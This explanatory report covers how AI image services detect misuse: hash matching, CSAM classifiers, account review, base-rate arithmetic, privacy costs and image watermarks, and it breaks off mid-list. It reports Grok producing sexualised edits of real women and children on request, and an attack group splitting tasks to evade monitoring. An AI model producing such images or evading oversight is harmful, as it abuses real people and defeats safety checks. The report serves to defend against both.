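A company can look for known CSAM without keeping copies of it by storing a hash, or fingerprint, of each known image and comparing these with the hash of every upload. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which identify exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which identify very similar images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone saves the picture in another format, so it misses many copies that a person would see as identical.

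PDQ is a perceptual hashing algorithm that Facebook released as open-source software in 2019. It turns a picture into 256 bits (ones and zeros) in four steps:

1. The software converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to a small grid by averaging neighbouring pixels.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes between light and dark to fine detail.
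3. It keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns, arranged 16 by 16.
4. It finds the median of those 256 numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

Resizing or compressing a picture mostly changes fine detail, which isn't part of the hash. The software also gives each picture a quality score, because a nearly uniform picture, such as a photo of a clear sky, has too few features for a reliable hash.

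The software compares two hashes by counting the positions where their bits differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. For example, the short hashes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. Two random 256-bit hashes would differ in about 128 positions.

PDQ's documentation, as quoted on the software package directory pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two hashes as a match if they differ in at most 31 bits. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) used a threshold of 30. The two thresholds are almost the same in practice because half the bits in a good-quality hash are ones, so the distance between two such hashes is always even.

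If every bit of the hash were a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would match less than once in 10^36 comparisons. Real pictures match by accident more often because many share a layout, such as a head and shoulders against a plain wall. To set a threshold, an engineer therefore needs to measure distances between unrelated pictures as well as between altered copies of the same picture. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) measured both for PDQ and several other algorithms on a million images.

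*Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used a much looser PDQ threshold of about 83 bits in its experiments and allowed a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a service with ten million harmless uploads a day would get 100,000 false matches each day.

Dalins and Boudry worked for the Australian Federal Police, so their team could test PDQ on 225,887 illegal images from ten real investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched their originals, and nearly all still matched after the team shrank them to 256 pixels on the longer side. PDQ did much worse when an edit covered, removed or moved a substantial part of the picture. The software can compute extra hashes to account for some of these edits, but Dalins and colleagues found that using them would require a threshold of nearly 60. Searches would also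 take longer.

A hash match means that somebody has already examined the picture and added it to a list. That makes it stronger evidence than a classifier's score, and it spares reviewers from seeing the same abuse again. But the evidence is only as good as the list, and a company has to get access to one. OpenAI tells developers that the matching software and the lists are separate, and that not every supplier provides both.

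### Why new images need a classifier

Hash matching only finds images that are already on a list. An image generator makes a new picture for almost every request, so hash matching can catch illegal uploads but very little of what a generator produces. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) reports that AI-generated material is a small share of all CSAM, but that AI has made it faster to create abusive pictures and easier to manipulate ordinary photographs of real children.

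Finding new child sexual abuse material requires a classifier, which is unusually difficult to build because the training material is itself illegal to possess. OpenAI trained and tested its November 2026 classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, a national reporting system. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the partnership gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. The classifier also has a separate signal for whether an abusive picture may be AI-generated, which could help investigators work out whether there is a child to find.

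Safeguards against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are even harder to test on an image generator. Developers usually test a safeguard by trying to make it fail, but in the United States it is illegal to try to produce CSAM even for this purpose, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). The company wants governments to legally protect responsible testing of this kind. Until they do, there is less direct evidence about how well generators resist requests for CSAM than requests for violent or hateful images.

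The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier covers both photographs and AI-generated images. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card reports weaker results for the youngest children, besides the racial gap described earlier, and lists video as untested. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, so it isn't neutral, but it has argued for years that all makers of these classifiers should publish such cards.

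The card also warns that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. Early users of the classifier got varied results. At fal, as described earlier, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, according to Newsroom America. These figures aren't directly comparable, because fal's covers only the highest scores and counts confirmed images, while invideo AI's counts bans, and a reviewer may have reasons not to ban someone. A third company, SafetyKit, reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

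### From detection to a report

OpenAI described how it handles CSAM in September 2025. The company compares uploads with hashes from its own child safety team and from a library vetted by Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-safety tools. It also runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to look for new material. Human experts review content only after a classifier flags it. OpenAI then reports every instance, including written requests for such material, to NCMEC and immediately bans the account.

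Checking uploaded images matters even when users don't ask the model to generate one. OpenAI found that some users had uploaded abusive images and asked for written descriptions of them, or made them part of a fictional story. It would not have found these cases by checking only generated images.

When the abuse comes through another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer, who can ban the user responsible. If the developer doesn't fix a persistent problem, OpenAI bans the developer. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video generator company Runway, describes a similar system that uses hash databases, a CSAM classifier, permanent bans and reports to NCMEC.

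NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The number of reports was 69% higher than in the same months of 2025, when the company made 75,027.

These numbers don't show how many people used the service for abuse. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and it files supplementary reports when it finds evidence of continuing abuse. The rise could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection. ROOST likewise expects national figures to increase as more companies get detection tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

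### How offline review works

Other kinds of misuse can't be checked against a list of known images, and sometimes no single image breaks a rule. Suppose someone uploads photographs of a colleague over four days and asks the model to put her in a bar, then to add a man beside her, then to change the date on a receipt, and finally to make a picture look as if a security camera took it. Each edit could be part of a harmless joke or a film project, but together they suggest that someone is faking evidence of an affair.

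To notice this, the service has to group events by account and then look for patterns, such as the same face in several uploads. For apps built by other companies, grouping depends on the user identifiers mentioned earlier. OpenAI tells developers to hash email addresses or usernames before sending them, so the identifier doesn't reveal who the person is.

A slower, more capable model can then check the whole series against the written policy. It might flag the four edits as probably connected and list the evidence for a human reviewer. The service can also rank cases by urgency. Google's Content Safety API, a classifier that other companies can use, gives higher review priority to images more likely to be CSAM.

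The reviewer decides whether the account broke a rule and how the company should respond. The company needs a tool to show reviewers the evidence, record their decisions and handle appeals. Large companies build their own, and ROOST offers a free one called Coop, which can also send reports to NCMEC.

The penalty can depend on how strong the evidence is and how serious the misuse would be. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find child abuse material. It also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities, Newsroom America reports.

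The argument for a warning, even in such a serious matter, is that some people stop or seek help if interrupted early, while a banned person can look elsewhere. A short pause also does less damage than a permanent ban if the flag was wrong. OpenAI developed the warnings with advice from organisations that work to prevent abuse and from two academics who had evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

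### Why one flag is weak evidence

As explained earlier, most flags will be wrong if violations are rare enough. The following calculation shows how large this effect can be, using OpenAI's figure of 4 billion images a week. It also uses 96.1% recall, the figure from the adversarial test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, although recall on ordinary traffic could be quite different. For illustration, it assumes that one image in 100,000 breaks the rules and that the check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images.

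With those numbers, 40,000 images a week break the rules. A second check examines only the flagged images, with 90% recall and the same 0.1% false positive rate. Its errors are independent of the first check's.

| | First check | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images flagged | about 38,400 | about 34,600 |
| Violating images missed | about 1,600 | about 5,400 |
| Harmless images flagged | about 4,000,000 | about 4,000 |
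| Precision | about 1% | about 90% |

About 99 in 100 flags from the first check are wrong. If each reviewer spent one minute per flag and reviewed images for 30 hours a week, the company would need about 2,200 reviewers to handle them all. It would need about 21 to handle only the flags that remain after the second check. However, the two checks together miss more than three times as many violating images as the first alone.

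This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two checks make independent errors. Both checks might wrongly flag a picture of a baby in a bath for the same reason. If the second check wrongly flagged 5% of the first one's mistakes instead of 0.1%, about 200,000 harmless images would remain flagged and precision would be 15%. A second check is therefore most useful when it relies on different evidence, such as the conversation or the account's history.

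An account's history can provide that evidence. Suppose an innocent user makes 50 images in a week, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag. About one such user in 20 will get at least one flag, but only about one in 53,000 will get three or more. At 96.1% recall, someone who makes five violating images will almost certainly get at least three flags. Waiting for three flags before opening a case would therefore prevent nearly all cases caused by false flags.

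False flags also cluster in particular accounts. A nurse illustrating a breastfeeding leaflet might trigger the same mistake with every picture, and 12 such flags would make the account look worse than one with a single flag. A company can use the number of flags to choose which accounts a person should examine, but it shouldn't suspend an account over that number until someone has checked what caused the flags. The rule is also unsuitable for the most serious content, because a company can't wait for a third violation before acting.

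### Misuse that monitoring misses

Grouping requests by account fails if one person divides them among several accounts. A company can look for links between the accounts, such as shared devices, payment details or internet connections. These links can mislead, because students in one residence or customers of one café may share a connection.

Misuse can also be spread across several companies' services. Someone might plan a scam with one company's model, make the photographs with another's and publish them on a third company's website. In an October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI described groups that used ChatGPT alongside other companies' AI tools. Each company sees only part of the operation, and that part may look ordinary.

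Companies can find more of these cases by exchanging signals. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme in which companies share signals about online child sexual exploitation. If one company wrongly flags someone, sharing that signal could harm them on other services too.

A user can also hide the purpose of a single account by making requests that are each harmless on their own. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had broken its attacks into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. The case involved code rather than images, but the same difficulty applies to both. It is some evidence that review across requests works,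 since Anthropic detected the group from its pattern of activity. Such review can come late, however, and the group had already broken into a few of its targets.

Companies can't monitor models that people run on their own computers, but they can catch some of the images those models produce when someone uploads them to a service that checks for known or suspected illegal images. Companies may never see images that people keep on a private computer or share through an encrypted service.

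### Privacy and wrongful suspensions

Monitoring requires a company to store and analyse conversations, nearly all of which come from people who have done nothing wrong. Users share medical photographs, family pictures and private problems with AI models, and some will share less if they think somebody might look at them.

The usual reply to privacy objections is that software does most of the checking and people see very little. Hash matching reveals nothing about a picture that doesn't match. OpenAI says that only trained experts on the responsible teams can see information about suspected child abuse, and that they review it only after a flag. How well this protects users' privacy depends on the precision of the flags. In the example above, a company that sent every flag from the first check to a reviewer would show its staff 4 million harmless images a week. The second check would reduce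 that to 4,000, improving privacy as well as lowering costs, though the software would still have analysed every image.

Stored conversations can also reach people outside the company. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests, which are small numbers for a service of its size. Deleting unflagged conversations sooner would reduce this risk by leaving less to hand over, but it would also give investigators less history for tracing an account's earlier activity.

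A separate objection is that users can't check whether a company's list of hashes covers only illegal images, because a hash doesn't show what the original picture contained. A government could press a company to add a political cartoon or a picture from a protest. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* examines the related danger that somebody could use image scanning on people's devices to watch physical places. Scanning on a user's own phone is more intrusive than checking pictures the user has chosen to send to a company, but the objection to secret lists applies to both. A child-safety organisation could vet the list, but that would reassure only people who trust the organisation. Independent audits would be a better answer.

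Wrongful suspension can do serious harm. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin because a doctor needed to see an infection. Google's systems flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google didn't restore the account, and he lost years of emails and photographs along with his phone number. Hash matching couldn't have caused this mistake, because the pictures were new. People at Google had also looked at the photographs, so human review doesn't prevent such mistakes if the reviewer lacks the context that makes a picture innocent.

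A more recent complaint, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, concerns text. In this post on OpenAI's developer forum, a recruiter described losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of professional computer security testers. The recruiter appealed, received a standard message upholding the decision, and suspected that nobody had read the appeal. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had other evidence, but a false positive is plausible because such résumés describe breaking into computers.

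Companies reply that they can correct mistakes through appeals and use milder penalties when the evidence is uncertain. For an appeal to be useful, a person who didn't make the first decision should review it, and the user needs to know roughly what triggered the suspension. Companies are reluctant to explain much because the same details would help people avoid detection. They could at least publish how many suspensions they reverse on appeal. A high figure would reveal a problem, though a low one wouldn't prove the decisions were right, since reviewers may confirm each other's mistakes.

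### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's AI model, to undress people in photographs, including children. Users replied to pictures that women had posted of themselves and asked Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly under the original photograph.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate came from a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it didn't examine the prompts. The estimate therefore includes images that broke no law and doesn't show how many were made by editing photographs of real people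 without their consent. The figure for children is less precise than the total because it is based on about 100 images in the sample.

Even with these reservations, this misuse was much easier to find than the rare violations in the base-rate example. If about 65% of the images were sexualised, a check with the error rates assumed in that example would have been right about more than 99.9% of the images it flagged. The requests were public, many used nearly the same words, and the original photograph was attached. Checking the photograph and the request together could have blocked many of them, and account monitoring could have identified the people who made them repeatedly. xAI had the information it needed, so its failure was in what it allowed and how it enforced its rules.

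The company's first major change, on 9 January 2026, was to limit image generation through Grok's public replies on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, because the company had their payment details, but it didn't make the images less harmful. Free users could still make images in the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

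Grok still produced sexualised images after the new restrictions were introduced. Reuters reporters tested it with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it produced such images for most of their prompts, including some in which they said the person hadn't consented. Grok was available through X, an app and a website, so a rule that covered only one of these would leave the others open.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. In the United Kingdom, the regulator Ofcom began investigating whether X had met its legal duty to protect people from illegal content, and the government said it would bring into force a law against creating intimate images of people without their consent. California's attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing such material. On 26 January the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed and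 reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to the network.

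## Watermarks added to a finished image

Account monitoring works only inside the service, but a watermark can identify a picture after someone posts it elsewhere. A company adds a post-hoc watermark after the generator has finished, so it works on any image, including a photograph.

### How two networks learn to hide and read bits

Most current post-hoc systems use two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and a string of bits, called the payload, and slightly changes the image's pixels to embed the payload. The decoder takes an image and estimates each bit of the payload, without needing the original image or the prompt.

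The two networks develop a shared code during training, which repeats four steps:

1. The encoder adds a random payload to a training image.
2. The software edits the marked image, for example by cropping, blurring or compressing it.
3. The decoder estimates the payload from the edited image.
4. The software measures how much the encoder changed the image and how many bits the decoder got wrong, then adjusts both networks to reduce the total.

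That total, called the loss, is a weighted sum:

Loss = a × (difference between the original and marked images) + b × (bit error after the edit)

Raising *a* makes the watermark fainter but harder to read, while raising *b* makes it more robust but easier to see. If *a* is too high, the encoder can reduce the loss most by leaving the image unchanged, and the decoder then does no better than chance. The developer chooses the payload's length before training. A longer payload must fit into the same small change to the image, so each bit gets a weaker signal.

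Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) were the first to train the whole system this way, in *HiDDeN*. They also added a third network, a critic that learns to distinguish marked images from unmarked ones. The encoder's loss increases when the critic succeeds, which pushes the encoder towards changes that are harder to spot.

Simulating an edit during training helps the watermark survive that edit. When Zhu and colleagues trained without simulated compression, the decoder recovered 50% of the bits after JPEG compression, no better than guessing. It recovered 85% when they included the simulation. They had to approximate JPEG because the real format rounds numbers, which makes it impossible to calculate how a small change by the encoder would affect the decoder's errors.

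In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) trained a model to add watermarks that survive when someone prints a picture and photographs the print. The edits they simulated during training included tilting, blurring, colour shifts, noise and compression. They tested 18 combinations of a camera with a printer or screen, and the decoder recovered 98.7% of the watermark's bits on average. A version trained without the tilting and blurring did no better than chance on printed pictures.

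StegaStamp's payload has 100 bits, 56 of which carry the message. Most of the others are redundant bits for error correction, which let software repair a few mistakes.

### How much the watermark changes the image

Engineers usually report the size of the change as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log10(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the original and marked pixel values. The highest value a pixel can have is 255. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. At 45 dB, the MSE is 255² / 10^4.5, or about 2.06. Its square root is about 1.4, so a typical pixel value has moved by about 1.4 out of 255. Each 6 dB drop in PSNR roughly doubles the typical change.

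Training HiDDeN for robustness made its watermark alter the image much more. The typical change in a pixel's brightness rose from about 1.5 levels in the version trained without edits (PSNR 44.6 dB) to 5.4 in the version trained on all the edits (PSNR 33.6 dB).

StegaStamp shows that a longer payload lowers image quality. Tancik and colleagues trained four versions and tuned each until the decoder recovered at least 95% of the bits. The last column is calculated from their PSNR figures.

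| Payload | PSNR | Typical change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 29.9 dB | 8.2 |
| 100 bits | 28.5 dB | 9.6 |
| 150 bits | 26.5 dB | 12.1 |
| 200 bits | 21.8 dB | 20.8 |

Extra bits reduce image quality much less if the watermark doesn't have to survive edits. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) reports that image quality (PSNR) fell by only 3 dB when the payload grew 256-fold in networks trained without simulated edits. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks.

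PSNR is an average over the whole image, so a few blotches in a clear sky barely affect it, although people notice them immediately. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares nine methods. An early version of Meta's Video Seal had the highest PSNR, 53.7 dB, because its artefacts were small, but they were very visible. It scored 1.07 on a model trained on people's judgments, where 1 means that 75% of observers would notice the difference. Pixel Seal's own watermark had a lower PSNR, 48.9 dB, but scored only 0.34.

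### Deciding whether an image is marked

A decoder outputs a string of bits for every image, marked or not. The detector therefore needs a rule for deciding when the bits match an expected payload too well to be a coincidence. If each bit from an unmarked image is like a fair coin toss, the chance that at least k of n bits match is:

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

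Suppose a company puts the same 48-bit payload in every image it generates. About 24 of the bits read from an unmarked image will match the payload by chance, but the probability that at least 41 match is about 3.1 × 10^-7. A detector that requires 41 matches would still make about 1,250 false matches in 4 billion checks of unmarked images.

A stricter threshold prevents nearly all of these false matches but misses more marked images after editing. The last three columns of the table show the share of marked images the detector would find if an edit left 95%, 90% or 80% of the bits correct, assuming bit errors are independent.

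| Matches required, of 48 | False matches in 4 billion checks | Found, 95% of bits correct | Found, 90% correct | Found, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | about 1,250 | 99.8% | 90% | 23% |
| 43 | about 27 | 97% | 65% | 6% |
| 45 | about 0.3 | 78% | 28% | 0.8% |

A longer payload eases this conflict because the fraction of bits that match by chance varies less when there are more bits. To keep the chance of a false match below one in a million, a detector needs 41 of 48 bits to match (85%), but only about 65% of 256 bits. A 256-bit watermark with 80% of its bits intact would pass that test almost every time. *Video Seal* (2024) makes a similar comparison, in which 90% accuracy on 64 bits is about as strong as 80% on 128. The gain is smaller if adding bits makes each bit harder to recover.

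*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) notes that even a perfect match on a 16-bit watermark doesn't meet the limit of one false match in a million. An unmarked image would match all 16 bits by chance about once in 65,000 checks.

They also found a much higher false positive rate in the detector supplied with TrustMark, Adobe's open watermark, which reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. This detector looks for any valid payload instead of a particular one, so unmarked images have many more ways to match. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore recommend checking for the expected payload.

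The coin-toss calculation is attractive because very low error rates are hard to measure. By one estimate, a detector would have to check 3,688 different unmarked images without a false positive to show, with 95% confidence, that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Confirming a rate of 3.1 × 10^-7 the same way would take about 12 million images. But as with perceptual hashes, real images may produce more false matches than the calculation predicts.

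### Google's SynthID-Image

Google announced its image watermark in August 2023. By October 2025 it had applied the watermark to more than ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a detailed description of the system. A year later Google put the total at more than 180 billion pieces of content (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026), including content from partners such as OpenAI. Google also opened its detector to the public that month (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026).

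SynthID-Image is independent of the image generator. Google has many generators and keeps replacing them, so a watermark tied to each one would require more and more detectors. With a post-hoc watermark, one detector can cover every generator, and the payload can record which one made the image. Engineers can also update the watermark without retraining a generator and measure its effect by comparing the same image with and without it.

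This independence has drawbacks. A post-hoc watermark always changes the image, and the user has to wait while the encoder adds it. Gowal and colleagues aim to add less than 10% to image generation time. They expect detection to run far more often than encoding, because websites may check most uploaded images, so the decoder also has to be fast.

People who run a generator themselves can also skip the watermarking step. In the open-source generator Stable Diffusion, this required changing a single line of code, according to *The Stable Signature* (2023).

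Google's team set four main requirements:

- **Effectiveness:** the detector finds the watermark in unedited images and rarely reports one in unmarked images.
- **Fidelity:** people can't see the watermark.
- **Robustness:** the watermark survives ordinary edits such as cropping, compression and phone filters.
- **Security:** the system resists deliberate removal and forgery.

They describe training the network to meet the first three by minimising the detector's errors on edited images while keeping the visible difference below a fixed limit. The network also learns to detect the watermark separately from reading its payload, so it can identify a marked image without being given the expected payload, and even when some bits are unreadable.

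#### Tests of fidelity

Gowal and colleagues relied mainly on people to judge fidelity. During development, team members tried to pick the marked version of an image from a side-by-side pair. The goal was for them to be right about half the time, as if guessing. The test images included logos, pixel art and nearly uniform pictures, which have little detail to hide a signal. A company can also leave such images unmarked.

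For the published comparison, outside raters saw one image at a time and reported any artefacts. The team collected 10,000 ratings for each method, half of them for marked images. They tested SynthID-O, a version of the watermark that Google offers to partners, with a 136-bit payload. It caused the smallest increase in reported artefacts, and StegaStamp caused the largest. The automatic measures, including PSNR, agreed poorly with the raters. For example, TrustMark-Q did well on those measures but badly with the raters.

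The team considers a watermark invisible if raters don't report significantly more artefacts in marked images than in unmarked ones. This test could miss a small effect. For example, if raters reported artefacts in a fifth of unmarked images, 5,000 ratings each of marked and unmarked images would be too few to reliably detect an increase of one percentage point.

#### Tests of ordinary edits

The team then applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. The table gives the share of marked images that each method detected. Spatial edits include cropping and rotation.

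| Method | Payload | All edits, random strength | All edits, full strength | Spatial edits, full strength | Combined edits, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 bits | 99.98% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 98% |
| Watermark Anything | 32 bits | 91% | 83% | 76% | 56% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 89% | 77% | 52% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 bits | 79% | 69% | 26% | 21% |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 72% | 67% | 16% | 27% |
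| InvisMark | 100 bits | 70% | 60% | 50% | 7% |

All the methods detected the watermark in at least 99.9% of unedited images, so they differ in how well they detect it after edits. StegaStamp, for example, detected it in every image after changes to image quality, such as compression, but in few images after spatial edits.

After the strongest combined edits, SynthID-O's detection rate was 98% with the separate detection score and 92% when the team counted matching payload bits instead.

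SynthID-O's lead is large, but Google chose the edits and probably trained its network on many of the same kinds, while the other methods were designed for different edits. The threshold is also too loose for a detector that checks images across the internet, because wrongly flagging 0.1% of billions of images would produce millions of false matches. The results don't show how many marked images SynthID-O would miss at a much stricter threshold.

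#### Setting the threshold from real images

Google's team doesn't rely on the coin-toss calculation to set its thresholds, because earlier work had shown that bits from unmarked images often aren't random. Instead, they run the detector on a large collection of images known to be unmarked. For a new image, they calculate:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (1 + total number of unmarked images)

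If 9 of 99,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the new one, p is 10 in 100,000, or 0.0001. The detector reports a watermark if p is below the chosen limit. It can also compare the image with a collection of marked images in the same way and report an uncertain result when neither comparison is clear.

This method doesn't require random bits, but it needs a large collection of unmarked images that resemble the ones people check. With N images in the collection, p can't be lower than 1/(N + 1), so a limit of 3.1 × 10^-7 would require more than 3 million images.

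### Pixel Seal and other newer methods

Meta released Pixel Seal, which has a 256-bit payload, two months after Google's paper. Its training loss drops the image-difference term. Souček and colleagues argue that this term penalizes a change in a smooth sky as much as the same change in grass, where it is much harder to see. They rely on the critic instead to make the watermark inconspicuous, and they weaken the watermark in smooth areas.

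Training has three stages. The networks first learn a strong, visible watermark. The critic and a gradual reduction in strength then make it less visible, and finally the networks continue training at the final strength. The decoder never did better than guessing when training started at the final strength, used the critic from the beginning, or restored the image-difference term with a large weight.

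One setting controls how strongly the critic responds to the watermark. Increasing it from 1 to 2.5 raised PSNR from 47.0 to 50.1 dB but lowered bit accuracy from 94% to 86% on images that had been cropped, compressed and changed in brightness.

In a test of the same combination on generated images, Pixel Seal recovered 91% of its bits, and InvisMark, a Microsoft method, recovered 94%. Pixel Seal's result was still much stronger evidence of a watermark because its payload was longer. By the coin-toss calculation, the probability of matching that many bits by chance was about 10^-50 for Pixel Seal and 10^-22 for InvisMark.

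Measured robustness also depends heavily on the choice of edits. InvisMark recovered 94% of its bits after Meta's combined edits but only 57% after Google's, at random strength. Neither company's paper compares SynthID-O with Pixel Seal, so it isn't clear which is more robust.

Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a different company, compared 25 versions of open image watermarks and found that Pixel Seal had the best balance of visibility, robustness, speed and cost. Their test used 85 images and 14 kinds of edit, and didn't include SynthID.

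Other recent work increases the payload. Meta's ChunkySeal carries 1,024 bits and uses a larger network. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) argues that existing networks waste much of their capacity. Its method carries up to 656 bits with the same network design that previously carried 256. Unlike most recent methods, it also uses a secret key to make forgery harder.

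As more companies add watermarks, one image may receive several, for example when someone generates it with one company's model and edits it with another's. The later watermark can damage the earlier one, so *Signpost Watermarking* (2026) trains a watermark to remain readable after other methods add theirs.

### What the payload can identify

The simplest watermark carries no message, so a detector can only determine whether it is present. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) calls this a zero-bit watermark. A company can get the same result by putting an identical payload in every image. Anyone who finds the payload learns that the image came from that company's system, but not who made it.

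A payload that varies can identify the generator, the business customer, the user or the individual image. A 30-bit number is enough to identify a billion users, and 38 bits would be enough to number every image that OpenAI's users make in a year at the current rate. SynthID-O's 136 bits leave plenty of room for error correction.

SynthID-O may need some of its 136 bits for error correction. It recovered 99.6% of its bits on average across edits of random strength. If the errors were independent, all 136 bits would be right in only about 57% of images. The real share is probably higher because errors cluster in heavily edited images, but without error correction, a single wrong bit in a user number could point to someone else.

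Searching for a match among many users also increases the risk of false matches. Suppose a company gives each of a million users a random 48-bit payload and counts at least 41 matching bits as a match. An unmarked image would then match at least one user about 27% of the time. To bring the risk back to that of a yes/no watermark, the company would have to require at least 47 matching bits. If an edit left 90% of the bits correct, the company would identify the user in only about 4% of marked images. A longer payload makes it much easier to identify users while keeping false matches rare, and so does checking for the watermark first and reading the user's number only if the check succeeds.

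Identifying users can help victims. If someone posts a fake nude of a classmate from an anonymous account, a user number in the watermark could lead the company to the person who made it, even if that person has since deleted the conversation. Investigators could also use the number to connect images that one person posted under different names.

The same connection could expose someone who has done nothing wrong. A dissident might publish an AI-generated cartoon of a president under a false name, believing that nothing in the file identifies them. Gesny and Giboulot describe a system in which a service gives every user an ID, which an outside party with the key can read from that user's images. If a government obtained the key and the list of users, it could identify the cartoonist. Most users wouldn't know about the risk, because the watermark is invisible.

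A fixed user number is a privacy risk even without the list of names. Anyone able to read the payloads could see that the same person made a political cartoon and a birthday card posted under their real name. A random number for each image would prevent this, since only the company could connect the numbers to an account.

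## Watermarks built in while the image is generated

An in-generation watermark is built in while the model makes the image, so unlike with a post-hoc watermark, an unmarked version never exists. To embed one, a company can choose the random numbers the generator starts from, retrain part of the generator, or influence the choices it makes along the way. Which of these methods are available depends on how the generator works.

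### Running a diffusion model backwards

Stable Diffusion, the open generator used in much of this research, starts from an array of 16,384 random numbers. They follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), so most are close to zero and about half are negative. At each of about 50 steps, a neural network guided by the prompt estimates the noise in the array, and the software removes some of it. This leaves a compressed description of the picture, called a latent, which a separate network, the decoder, turns into pixels.

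At every step, the array is a mixture of the two:

current array = √a × (clean latent) + √(1 − a) × (noise)

The number *a* rises from almost 0 at the start to almost 1 at the end. Once the network has estimated the noise, the software can solve for the clean latent and mix it with the estimated noise again in the proportions for the next, less noisy step. DDIM, a common version of this process, adds no new randomness, so the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same picture.

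The software can also mix the two in the proportions for the next *noisier* step. Repeating this process, called inversion, turns a finished picture into an estimate of its starting noise. The result is inexact because each step should use the network's output for the noisier array. The software doesn't have that array yet, so it uses the output for the current one. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) that inversion works well enough even without the prompt, which a detector usually doesn't have.

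### Tree-Ring

Wen and colleagues used inversion to detect a pattern placed in the starting noise. To place the pattern, they applied a Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves, and replaced the values for the broadest waves with a set of concentric rings. Each ring has a single value, and together these values form the key. The software then converts the result back into noise and generates the picture as usual. The method requires no retraining, and the watermark slightly changes the layout of the scene instead of adding a pattern on top.

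The shape is useful because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after a rotation.

To check an image, the detector inverts it and measures how far the recovered values are from the key:

score = (sum of squared differences from the key) / (average squared size of the recovered values)

Inverting an ordinary photograph gives something close to Gaussian noise. The detector uses a standard statistical formula to calculate the probability that such noise would by chance score as low as the image being tested, and it reports a watermark if that probability is below a chosen limit.

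Tree-Ring carries no message, and according to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), its detector can distinguish only a small number of keys, so it isn't suitable for identifying users. The rings also make the starting noise less random than the generator is designed for, which can affect the pictures.

### Noise that carries a key but looks random

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, avoided the unusual noise and added a 256-bit payload. Their method has three steps:

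1. The software repeats the payload until it fills the array, which takes 64 copies at one bit per number.
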